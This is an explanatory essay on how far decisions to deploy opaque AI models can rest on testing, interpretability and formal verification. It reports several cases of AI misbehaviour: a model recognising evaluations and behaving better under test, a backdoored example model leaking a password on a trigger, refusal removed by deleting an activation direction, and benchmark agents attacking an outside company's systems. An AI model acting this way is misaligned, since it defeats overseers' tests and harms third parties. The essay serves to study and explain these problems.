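# Understanding a Neural Network and Proving It Safe: What Decisions to Deploy AI Can Rest On

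## The decision to deploy a system nobody can fully read

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the program does well on a set of examples. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people use to write software, summarise financial documents and operate computers, run on networks with billions of weights. Engineers can inspect every weight, but they cannot yet tell from the weights how the network will behave in a situation nobody has tried. Such a system is *opaque*, meaning that its behaviour comes from learned numbers that no one wrote or can fully read.

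Companies deploy opaque systems, so somebody has to judge whether each one is safe enough. Researchers can now explain parts of how a network works, but an explanation is weaker than a proof that the network will do no harm. The people who make these decisions usually have test results, a few partial explanations and no proof. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about how far a decision can rest on that evidence.

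### How a network comes by its weights

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which is a small calculation. It takes numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ from the neurons before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the constant b along with the weights. The result, a, is the neuron's *activation*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. In an image network, early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed.

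A language model starts with random weights. Developers feed it text, and at each point it predicts the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word. An algorithm measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This first stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

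A second stage, post-training, rewards the outputs that people prefer and penalises the ones they do not. During this stage, a model typically learns to refuse requests such as help with a chemical weapon, without anyone writing code that makes it refuse. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so they end up selecting the model partly for looking good on those tests.

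### Every number and very little meaning

Programmers write ordinary software for a purpose. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, that is because somebody decided it should and a programmer wrote the code. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, used this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 to explain how the company's models differ. When a model picks one word over another, no one programmed that choice. Large conventional programs also surprise their makers, but a programmer can trace a fault to a particular line and ask what it was for, whereas a model's weights have no recorded purpose.

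The number of weights is only part of the difficulty. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, compare a deep network with a model that predicts a person's salary from two facts:

salary = w₁ × age + w₂ × years of schooling

This model also learns its weights from data, and anyone can read them. Each weight belongs to one fact about the person, and its size shows how much that fact counts in the prediction. A weight in a deep network doesn't correspond to a single fact in this way, because it multiplies an activation that itself depends on thousands of other weights. Changing it can slightly alter the answers to many unrelated questions. Rudner and Toner object to the phrase "black box" because the numbers are visible and the arithmetic is understood. People lack a way to connect those numbers to anything they care about, such as why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

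We can always find out what a network does with a given input by running it, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of twenty tokens. That is more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball borrows the idea of *computational irreducibility* from the scientist Stephen Wolfram: the behaviour of some systems can be predicted only by carrying out the whole computation. Ball suspects that neural networks are like this, and that some of what they contain will never have an explanation that satisfies a human reader. This is a hunch, and Ball admits that attempts to explain networks have already gone better than expected. Even if the hunch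 is right, people can still know some things about a system they cannot fully predict, just as they know that a shuffled deck holds four aces without knowing the order of the cards. To judge a model safe, a company needs to know that certain sentences and actions will not occur, which does not require foreseeing every sentence the model will write.

### Testing, inspecting, proving

Most of what anyone knows about today's models comes from *behavioural evaluation*, which means testing a model by its outputs alone. Laboratories give the model a task and watch what it does, much as one would test a person, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe it in *Behind the Curtain*. Some tests are fixed sets of questions. In others, known as *red-teaming*, people or programs act as attackers and search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions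 partly on such results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although failing to find a danger does not show that the danger is small. A model may also be able to tell a test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, reported in January 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations as tests. When researchers altered the internals of a test model to make it treat the situation as real, its behaviour got worse.

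*Mechanistic interpretability*, or interpretability for short, is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. A person who knew how a model worked could, in principle, deduce what it would do in situations that testers cannot stage. By January 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in its audits of new models before release, but its coverage of those computations was incomplete. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million *features*, internal patterns that match recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized commercial model. Amodei estimated in 2025 that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

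*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that a system meets its specification on every allowed input. The *specification* precisely states a property, such as "the output never exceeds 1.5", and the inputs and conditions over which it must hold. Such a proof would cover all 10⁹⁴ of those short prompts. For a language model, the first obstacle is writing the specification, because somebody has to define "dangerous request" exactly enough for a computer to work with, and ordinary English offers no such definition.

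### Who decides, and when a model counts as deployed

In the United States, the decision to release a model lies mostly with the company that built it. VandeHei and Allen reported in September 2026 that developers face no required oversight from any federal agency or outside body of safety experts, and that they decide for themselves when to disclose worrying behaviour. Developers also set their own level of acceptable risk, and there is no established way to check that choice before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

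Regulators and customers still influence whether a model is deployed for particular uses. Amodei gives mortgage lending as a case where opacity is literally a legal barrier, because a lender that must by law explain why it turned down a mortgage cannot hand the decision to a model that no one can explain. A US Senate roadmap on AI policy, which Ball quotes, similarly states that an opaque system may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model therefore makes its own deployment decision, generally with less information than the developer had.

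Deployment means putting a model to real use, whether or not the public can use it. A company that uses its newest model to work on its own code has deployed it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assessed the model Claude Opus 4 and, in examining possible routes to catastrophe, concentrated on use inside Anthropic or within a major government. In August 2026 the company disclosed a more powerful system, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rule that applied only at public release would not cover a model kept internal.

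It is also unclear what counts as "internal". Anthropic pays outside contractors to chat with its models and rate the answers, but its first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider the platforms they use. The company has since corrected its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors had also exploited a flaw, which remained open for several weeks, to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. None of this was a public launch, so a decision process that began only at launch would have missed it.

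### Why the question presses in late 2026

Models increasingly work as *agents*, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, reports that the best agents had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people just over two hours. It also cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, so the two-hour figure is already out of date.

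AI is also speeding up the research that produces the next model. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems and made its AI research significantly faster, though probably not yet twice as fast. Axios reported that in the same month Anthropic said it trusted its assessment of Model 2 less than its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability. OpenAI was then holding back its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

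The heads of both companies have been frank about how little they know. Writing about the inside of the models in April 2025, Amodei said, "We do not understand how our own AI creations work." VandeHei and Allen reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on 1 September 2026 that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman meant what very capable AI will do to the world.

### A refusal, explained

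Suppose a company wants to release a new model. Its testers have sent the model a hundred thousand dangerous requests, for things like nerve agents and malicious code, and it has refused every one. The company's researchers have also found a small group of neurons that becomes active when a request is dangerous and pushes the model towards refusing. If they switch the group off, the model complies with dangerous requests, and if they force it on, the model refuses even a request for a soup recipe.

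The case is invented, but researchers have understood simpler behaviour this well. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a *circuit*, a small set of internal connections, that a model uses to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit still works when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit. It is hard to ask for a better explanation of one behaviour. However, OpenAI built these models to be easy to interpret, and they are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, large parts of what they compute remain unexplained.

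The company that found the refusal mechanism knows that the model refused every request on the list. It also knows that this group of neurons helped cause those refusals, because the refusals stopped when it switched the group off. Unlike a company that had only run the tests, it can monitor the group while the model is in use and, when a cleverly worded request gets through, check whether the group was inactive.

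It does not know:

- whether the group becomes active for dangerous requests unlike those on the list, in a rare language, say, or broken into twenty steps that each look innocent;
- whether the model can produce the same dangerous text by a route that bypasses the group;
- whether the mechanism works the same way when nothing about the situation suggests a test, or after the next round of post-training has changed the weights;
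- whether the model will cause harm of some other kind, which has nothing to do with refusing.

The researchers have explained a set of past refusals, but the release decision depends on how the model will respond to future requests. The company would like to claim that the model withholds its help for every dangerous request in every context, and a single counterexample would make that claim false.

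Even a proof of that claim would not address the last item on the list. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Their assigned task was ordinary and contained no dangerous request for them to refuse.

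## What it means to understand a neural network

The company in the refusal example knew that a group of neurons had caused some refusals, but not how those neurons detected a dangerous request or what the rest of the network was computing. Researchers use "understanding" for achievements that vary widely in difficulty, from finding a piece of information in the activations to accounting for everything a network does.

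| What the researcher claims | Usual method | What the method outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain a piece of information | Probe | A score for each input |
| A component causes a behaviour | Activation patching | A number for each component, showing how much it affects the answer |
| A series of internal steps produces a behaviour | Attribution graph | A diagram of the steps for one prompt |
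| The explanation covers the whole network | Sparse autoencoders, so far only in part | A list of active features, plus an unexplained remainder |

### Finding information with a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activations. To build one for dangerous requests, they:

1. collect requests and label each one dangerous or harmless;
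2. run the model on every request and record the activations at one layer, a list of numbers h;
3. search for a list of weights w that makes the score h · w high for dangerous requests and low for harmless ones;
4. check the scores on requests that played no part in the search.

The probe does not change the model. It computes a score, the dot product h · w, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A fixed function then turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−h·w)). If h = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (1, 0.5, 2), the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the probe gives a 92% probability that the request is dangerous.

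Probes take little compute and are often accurate. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and controlling 500 concepts in two of Google's small Gemma 2 models. It scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes averaged 0.940, but a classifier that used only how often each word appeared in the text, and nothing from inside the model, averaged 0.914. A probe's accuracy may therefore mostly reflect how easy the concept is to spot in the text. Even if the information is in the activations, the network may not use it.

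### Changing activations to find causes

To learn whether a model uses something, researchers change it and watch the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field from November 2026, explain the procedure with an invented model that has a backdoor. If a prompt starts with a secret trigger and continues "The default admin password is", the model gives away the password. To find where the model stores this association, researchers:

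1. run the model on the prompt and save the activations at every layer;
2. run it again with random noise added to the prompt's internal representation, so that the password no longer comes out;
3. repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation at a single layer, and measure how far the password's score recovers;
4. do the same for each of the other layers, and then for each word of the prompt.

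This is *activation patching*. A common way to express the result is

recovery = (patched score − noisy score) / (original score − noisy score)

Suppose the password scores 10 in the original run, 2 in the noisy run and 8 when researchers restore layer 5. Layer 5 has a recovery of (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. A map of these numbers shows where the model keeps the association but not how it works. The numbers need not add up to 100%, because two layers may each be enough on their own. Networks also show *self-repair*, in which other components make up for one that researchers have disturbed, so an important component can appear to do nothing. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists self-repair among the obstacles to understanding a network completely.

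Researchers can also add a direction to the activations while the model writes, which they call *steering*. The refusal mechanism in the invented example has a real counterpart. Google DeepMind cites a finding that a single direction in the activations controls refusal, and that removing that direction makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

A direction can reliably show that a concept is present in a network's activations and still be poor at causing the network to express it. To test steering, Wu and colleagues added the direction w from each probe to the activations and had a second AI model grade the answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. They combined the grades with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any criterion made the overall score zero. The probes, which had detected concepts well,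 averaged 0.098 out of 2. A simpler direction, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, detected concepts about equally well but scored more than twice as high on steering, at 0.239.

### More features than neurons

Patching works best when researchers know which component to change, and single neurons are usually a poor choice. When Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they found some neurons that represented a recognisable word or concept, but Amodei recalls that the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated ones. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a distinct pattern across many neurons, with the patterns overlapping.

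Two neurons can hold three features in this way. Plot one neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, and give the features three directions, v₁, v₂ and v₃, which are arrows of length 1 at 120° to each other. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the strengths of the features, the activations are

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃

To read the first feature back, take the dot product with v₁. Because the cosine of 120° is −½,

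h · v₁ = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so those two features are read at half their true strength. The scheme works as long as few features are present at once. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles to each other, with much less interference.

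Neither of the two neurons represents a feature, so anyone who studied them one at a time would get confusing results. The idea that features correspond to directions is a hypothesis, and some researchers dispute it.

### Pulling the features apart

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the overlapping features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard recipe. Researchers record a great many activations x from one layer of the model, and the autoencoder handles each of them in two steps:

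z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The first step turns x into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature. The function σ sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. The second step tries to rebuild x from the features that remain, and each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the W's, the b's and the thresholds to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

as small as possible. The first term is the squared size of the mistake in the rebuilt activation, and the second counts the features in use. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises using many features.

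Nobody chooses the features in advance. Once they are found, another AI model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it. Some features are surprisingly subtle, such as Anthropic's feature for "genres of music that express discontent". The label is only a guess, and Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a clear meaning without affecting what the model does.

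The remainder, e = x − x̂, is the *reconstruction error*. When Jørgensen and Hansen steer a model by changing a feature, they follow common practice and add e back before the model continues, so the model still runs partly on what the autoencoder did not reconstruct. This matters because the error is not just random noise. When Google DeepMind's researchers made their autoencoders larger, they found new concepts in what had previously been error, and no sign that the error was going away.

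### Tracing the steps

A list of features is like a list of the parts in an engine, and researchers also want to know how the parts work together. In section 1, OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit came from a model that the company had built to be easy to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for ordinary models. It works in five steps:

1. Train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict what the model's blocks of neurons will output from what goes into them, using features that are easier to interpret.
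2. Substitute the transcoder for those blocks. The result is a *replacement model*.
3. Choose one prompt. Hold fixed the original model's attention on that prompt, meaning which earlier words it draws on at each point, and add a correction wherever the transcoder gets something wrong.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature directly affects each later feature and the final answer. With attention fixed, these effects simply add up.
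5. Change some of the features in the original model and check that its output shifts as the calculation predicts.

The output is an *attribution graph*. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for drawing these graphs, the graph shows the direct effect of each input token, active feature and error on the other features and on the possible next tokens. Amodei gives the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" as an example. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to activate Austin. Researchers can test this account by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, which should change the answer to Sacramento.

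The method has spread beyond the company that invented it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. But each graph covers only one prompt, and the same model may handle a reworded question differently. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another.

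### What "87% recovered" means

Published explanations often come with an impressive percentage, and its meaning depends on what the researchers measured.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. When they removed the other heads' normal contributions, the circuit kept 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names on sentences of this type.

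Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model more broadly, on varied text. For an 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original about half the time. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves.

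A common measure for autoencoders is *loss recovered*. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compare the increase in the model's text prediction error with the increase when they set those activations to zero. Suppose the error is normally 2.0, rises to 10 with the layer zeroed and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is then (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2), or 95%, which sounds excellent mainly because zeroing the layer raises the error so much.

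Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a stricter test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). When reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder replaced the original activations in GPT-4, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Most of what GPT-4 had gained from the other nine-tenths was in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

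### Accounting for a whole network

None of these percentages shows when an explanation is complete. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, defines a complete explanation in *AlgZoo* (2026), its collection of very small networks. For ARC, explaining a network means working out its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on a sample of inputs. The explanation is complete if it leaves no more coincidence unexplained than training introduced. ARC measures both amounts in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

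One of the networks has 10 weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to pick out the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. Its answer depends on whether a quantity Δ is positive or negative, and ARC's researchers proved that

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, the sign of Δ is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ would have to be exactly equal for a perfect score, and they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹. The network therefore fails only when the two inputs are almost equal, which happens about once in 2π × 2¹¹, or 13,000, cases. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The argument relied on about 40 bits of coincidence, which is plausibly what training put in, so ARC counts the network as fully understood.

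ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found that 5 of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving one number out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the researchers could not match them to anything in the hand-built version, so they cannot show that the trained network uses the same algorithm.

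Even careful explanations of small networks have needed replacing. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 one team explained how networks learn group operations, a family of simple algebraic tasks. In 2024 a second team found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

Commercial models are far larger, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should begin with small models because the patterns they find there may recur in larger ones. It says a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach them a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2, but concedes that full understanding might be impossible. ARC's results don't settle this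 disagreement, but even a model with 432 weights has proved very difficult to understand.

### Amodei's target and DeepMind's change of direction

In April 2025 Amodei was optimistic that researchers could build an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely reveal a model's problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. He set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though his strong bet was only that the field would get there within five to ten years. He wanted to hurry because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable not to know how such systems work.

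His optimism had some basis. Over the previous year, researchers had learned to pick out millions of concepts in a model and to trace its steps. In one exercise, colleagues deliberately trained a flaw into a model, and several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Eight months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for safety and judge its methods by *proxy tasks*, tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce reconstruction error while keeping few features active. In hindsight, it could not say how useful a lower error was unless the error reached zero. The team had expected probes built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary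 probes, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from models also went poorly.

*AxBench* had pointed the same way in January 2025. Its average scores include:

| Method | Detecting a concept (0.5 is guessing) | Steering towards it (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (further training) of all the weights | Not tested | 0.676 |
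| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues tried full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and 20 of the concepts, but the autoencoders' deficit is far too large for that to matter. They acknowledge that part of the deficit may come from bad labels. If an autoencoder has a good feature for baseball but the feature has the wrong automatic label, the autoencoder will fail the test for that concept.

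Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation in May 2026. They labelled features using the tags that people attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The autoencoders then scored nearly as well as LoRA, but still below prompting. At least the good features were therefore better than *AxBench*'s results had suggested. The method selects for such features, because it keeps only the 50 best matches that pass its filters, one of which estimates how well a feature will steer. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

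Google DeepMind's first example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised some of Anthropic's tests. Its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts, used the difference in activations between them as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model took the tests. The rate rose to about 8%. The direction may also have carried something that made the model behave worse. DeepMind's researchers doubt this but say that anyone using the technique has to check for it. Anthropic's researchers had fixed a broken test of a leading commercial model while understanding very little of how the model worked, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew the lesson that simple methods can beat elaborate ones.

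Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thinks partial understanding can still be useful. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarised the case by saying that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps. The team still recommends autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. Others think the team is giving up too early. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their theories before inventing them. DeepMind's researchers concede that some of the field should keep doing such work, but they disagree about how much.

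As of December 2026, the field looks closer to DeepMind's assessment than to Amodei's goal for 2027, whether he meant the start or the end of that year. Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully explain many behaviours, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. Training the transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can already take thousands of hours of processor time. Barez and colleagues also say that the belief that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

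Researchers have begun to let AI agents choose and run interpretability tools. One of the newer tools is a model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. Barez and colleagues report that tools of this kind have so far given the agents no clear advantage over studying the studied model's outputs alone. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's approach, argues that the descriptions can contain made-up thoughts and that nobody can trace a description back to a particular part of the activation.

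## What it means to verify a neural network

ARC counts its network with 10 weights as fully understood, although the network occasionally picks the wrong number. Verification is stricter because it requires the network to be right every time, so this network would fail.

To verify a network f is to prove a statement of this form:

*for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) satisfies property P*

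X and P together make up the specification. An input in X whose output breaks P is a *counterexample*.

A common example is *local robustness*. For a photograph that a network correctly labels as a stop sign, X is the set of all images that differ from it by at most a small amount δ at each pixel, and P is "the label is still 'stop sign'". A proof covers all of these images, but it doesn't cover a second photograph of the same sign taken from one step to the left, because that photograph differs from the first by more than δ at some pixels.

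### Sound and complete verifiers

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a specified property and reports that the property holds, fails, or is undetermined. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a false property holds. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reports either that the property holds or that it fails. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always reports "undetermined" is sound and one that approves every property is complete.

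Soundness matters more than completeness for a safety decision, because an unsound verifier may certify a dangerous system, while an incomplete one may waste a day of computing.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. One of them, SobolBox, tries many inputs, searches near the promising ones for the most extreme outputs, and approves a property if no output it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these approvals as "high-confidence but unsound".

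### Proving that a small network stays below 1.5

Many networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units make a network that clips its input at 1:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − 1)

y = a − b

Let X be the numbers from 0 to 2, and let P be "y never exceeds 1.5". P is true, because y equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. A verifier has to prove this without trying infinitely many values of x.

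The cheapest method, *interval arithmetic*, tracks only the smallest and largest value that each quantity could take:

1. x lies between 0 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2.
2. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The upper bound of 2 combines a = 2 with b = 0, but no single input produces both, because a = 2 requires x = 2 and b = 0 requires x to be 1 or less.

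A more careful verifier splits the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and keeps the formulas instead of only their bounds:

- For x from 0 to 1, a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, a = x and b = x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The exact range is 0 to 1, and the property holds.

Splitting works less well without the formulas. On a piece of width w in the upper half, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1 + w, so pieces half a unit wide are enough to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. It is also true that y never exceeds 1, but no finite number of pieces proves this, so interval arithmetic with splitting is incomplete, though it is sound.

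Verifiers can also avoid some splits by replacing a bent function with a straight line that lies below it. For any α between 0 and 1, b is at least α(x − 1), so y is at most x − α(x − 1), whose largest value on X is 2 − α. This bound falls from a useless 2 at α = 0 to exactly 1 at α = 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 contests, searches for good lines and splits into cases when the lines are not enough.

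*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains the principle behind such shortcuts. If a simpler shape encloses every possible output and the whole shape satisfies the property, then the network must too. If part of the shape violates the property, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in that part.

### Why the general problem is hard

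A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. If k units could each be in either state, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, so ten such units give up to 1,024 cases and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The clipping network has two cases, since its first unit is always on when x is positive.

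Some methods skip most of these cases, but no known method is fast on every network, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. That means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as a large family of difficult search problems. A fast general method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all.

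One member of that family asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". It is possible to build this puzzle out of ReLU units. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

ReLU(r − p − q)

equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network's inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable needs a second check:

p − ReLU(2p − 1)

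For p between 0 and 1, this is zero only when p is 0 or 1. One output is the sum of the clause checks, and another is the sum of the variable checks. An input that makes both outputs zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly find such an input, or prove that none exists, would quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

The contest organisers use the same connection to catch faulty verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 networks built from random puzzles whose answers the designer knew in advance.

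*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this verification problem remains NP-complete for networks with only one layer. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify.

Networks trained for robustness are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include such networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66.0% that its answer stays correct when every colour value shifts by up to 2 parts in 255. A network of the same design, trained for shifts four times as large, classifies 57.2% correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%.

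### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers first stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They later replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units, took as input five numbers describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

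Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a bad answer between the simulated points, as the verifier could. Katz and colleagues proved that for 42 of the networks, the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, a fault that required retraining.

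Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing in total, and the verifier ran out of time on another four networks. Checking every case would have taken far longer, because the verifier often had to split on only about a tenth of the units to determine the states of all the rest.

Another property poorly described what the engineers wanted. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks. The engineers then judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks were designed to prefer repeating their previous advice. The networks had just five inputs and five outputs, so people could see from the counterexamples that the specification was at fault.

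### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are still part of the yearly contest, where verifiers now get 116 seconds for each question. The 2026 contest's main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. They include:

| Network | Property | Parameters (weights and constants) | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | The drone remains stable | 275 | About 27 seconds |
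| Sentence classifier | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same label | 4,000 | 20 seconds |
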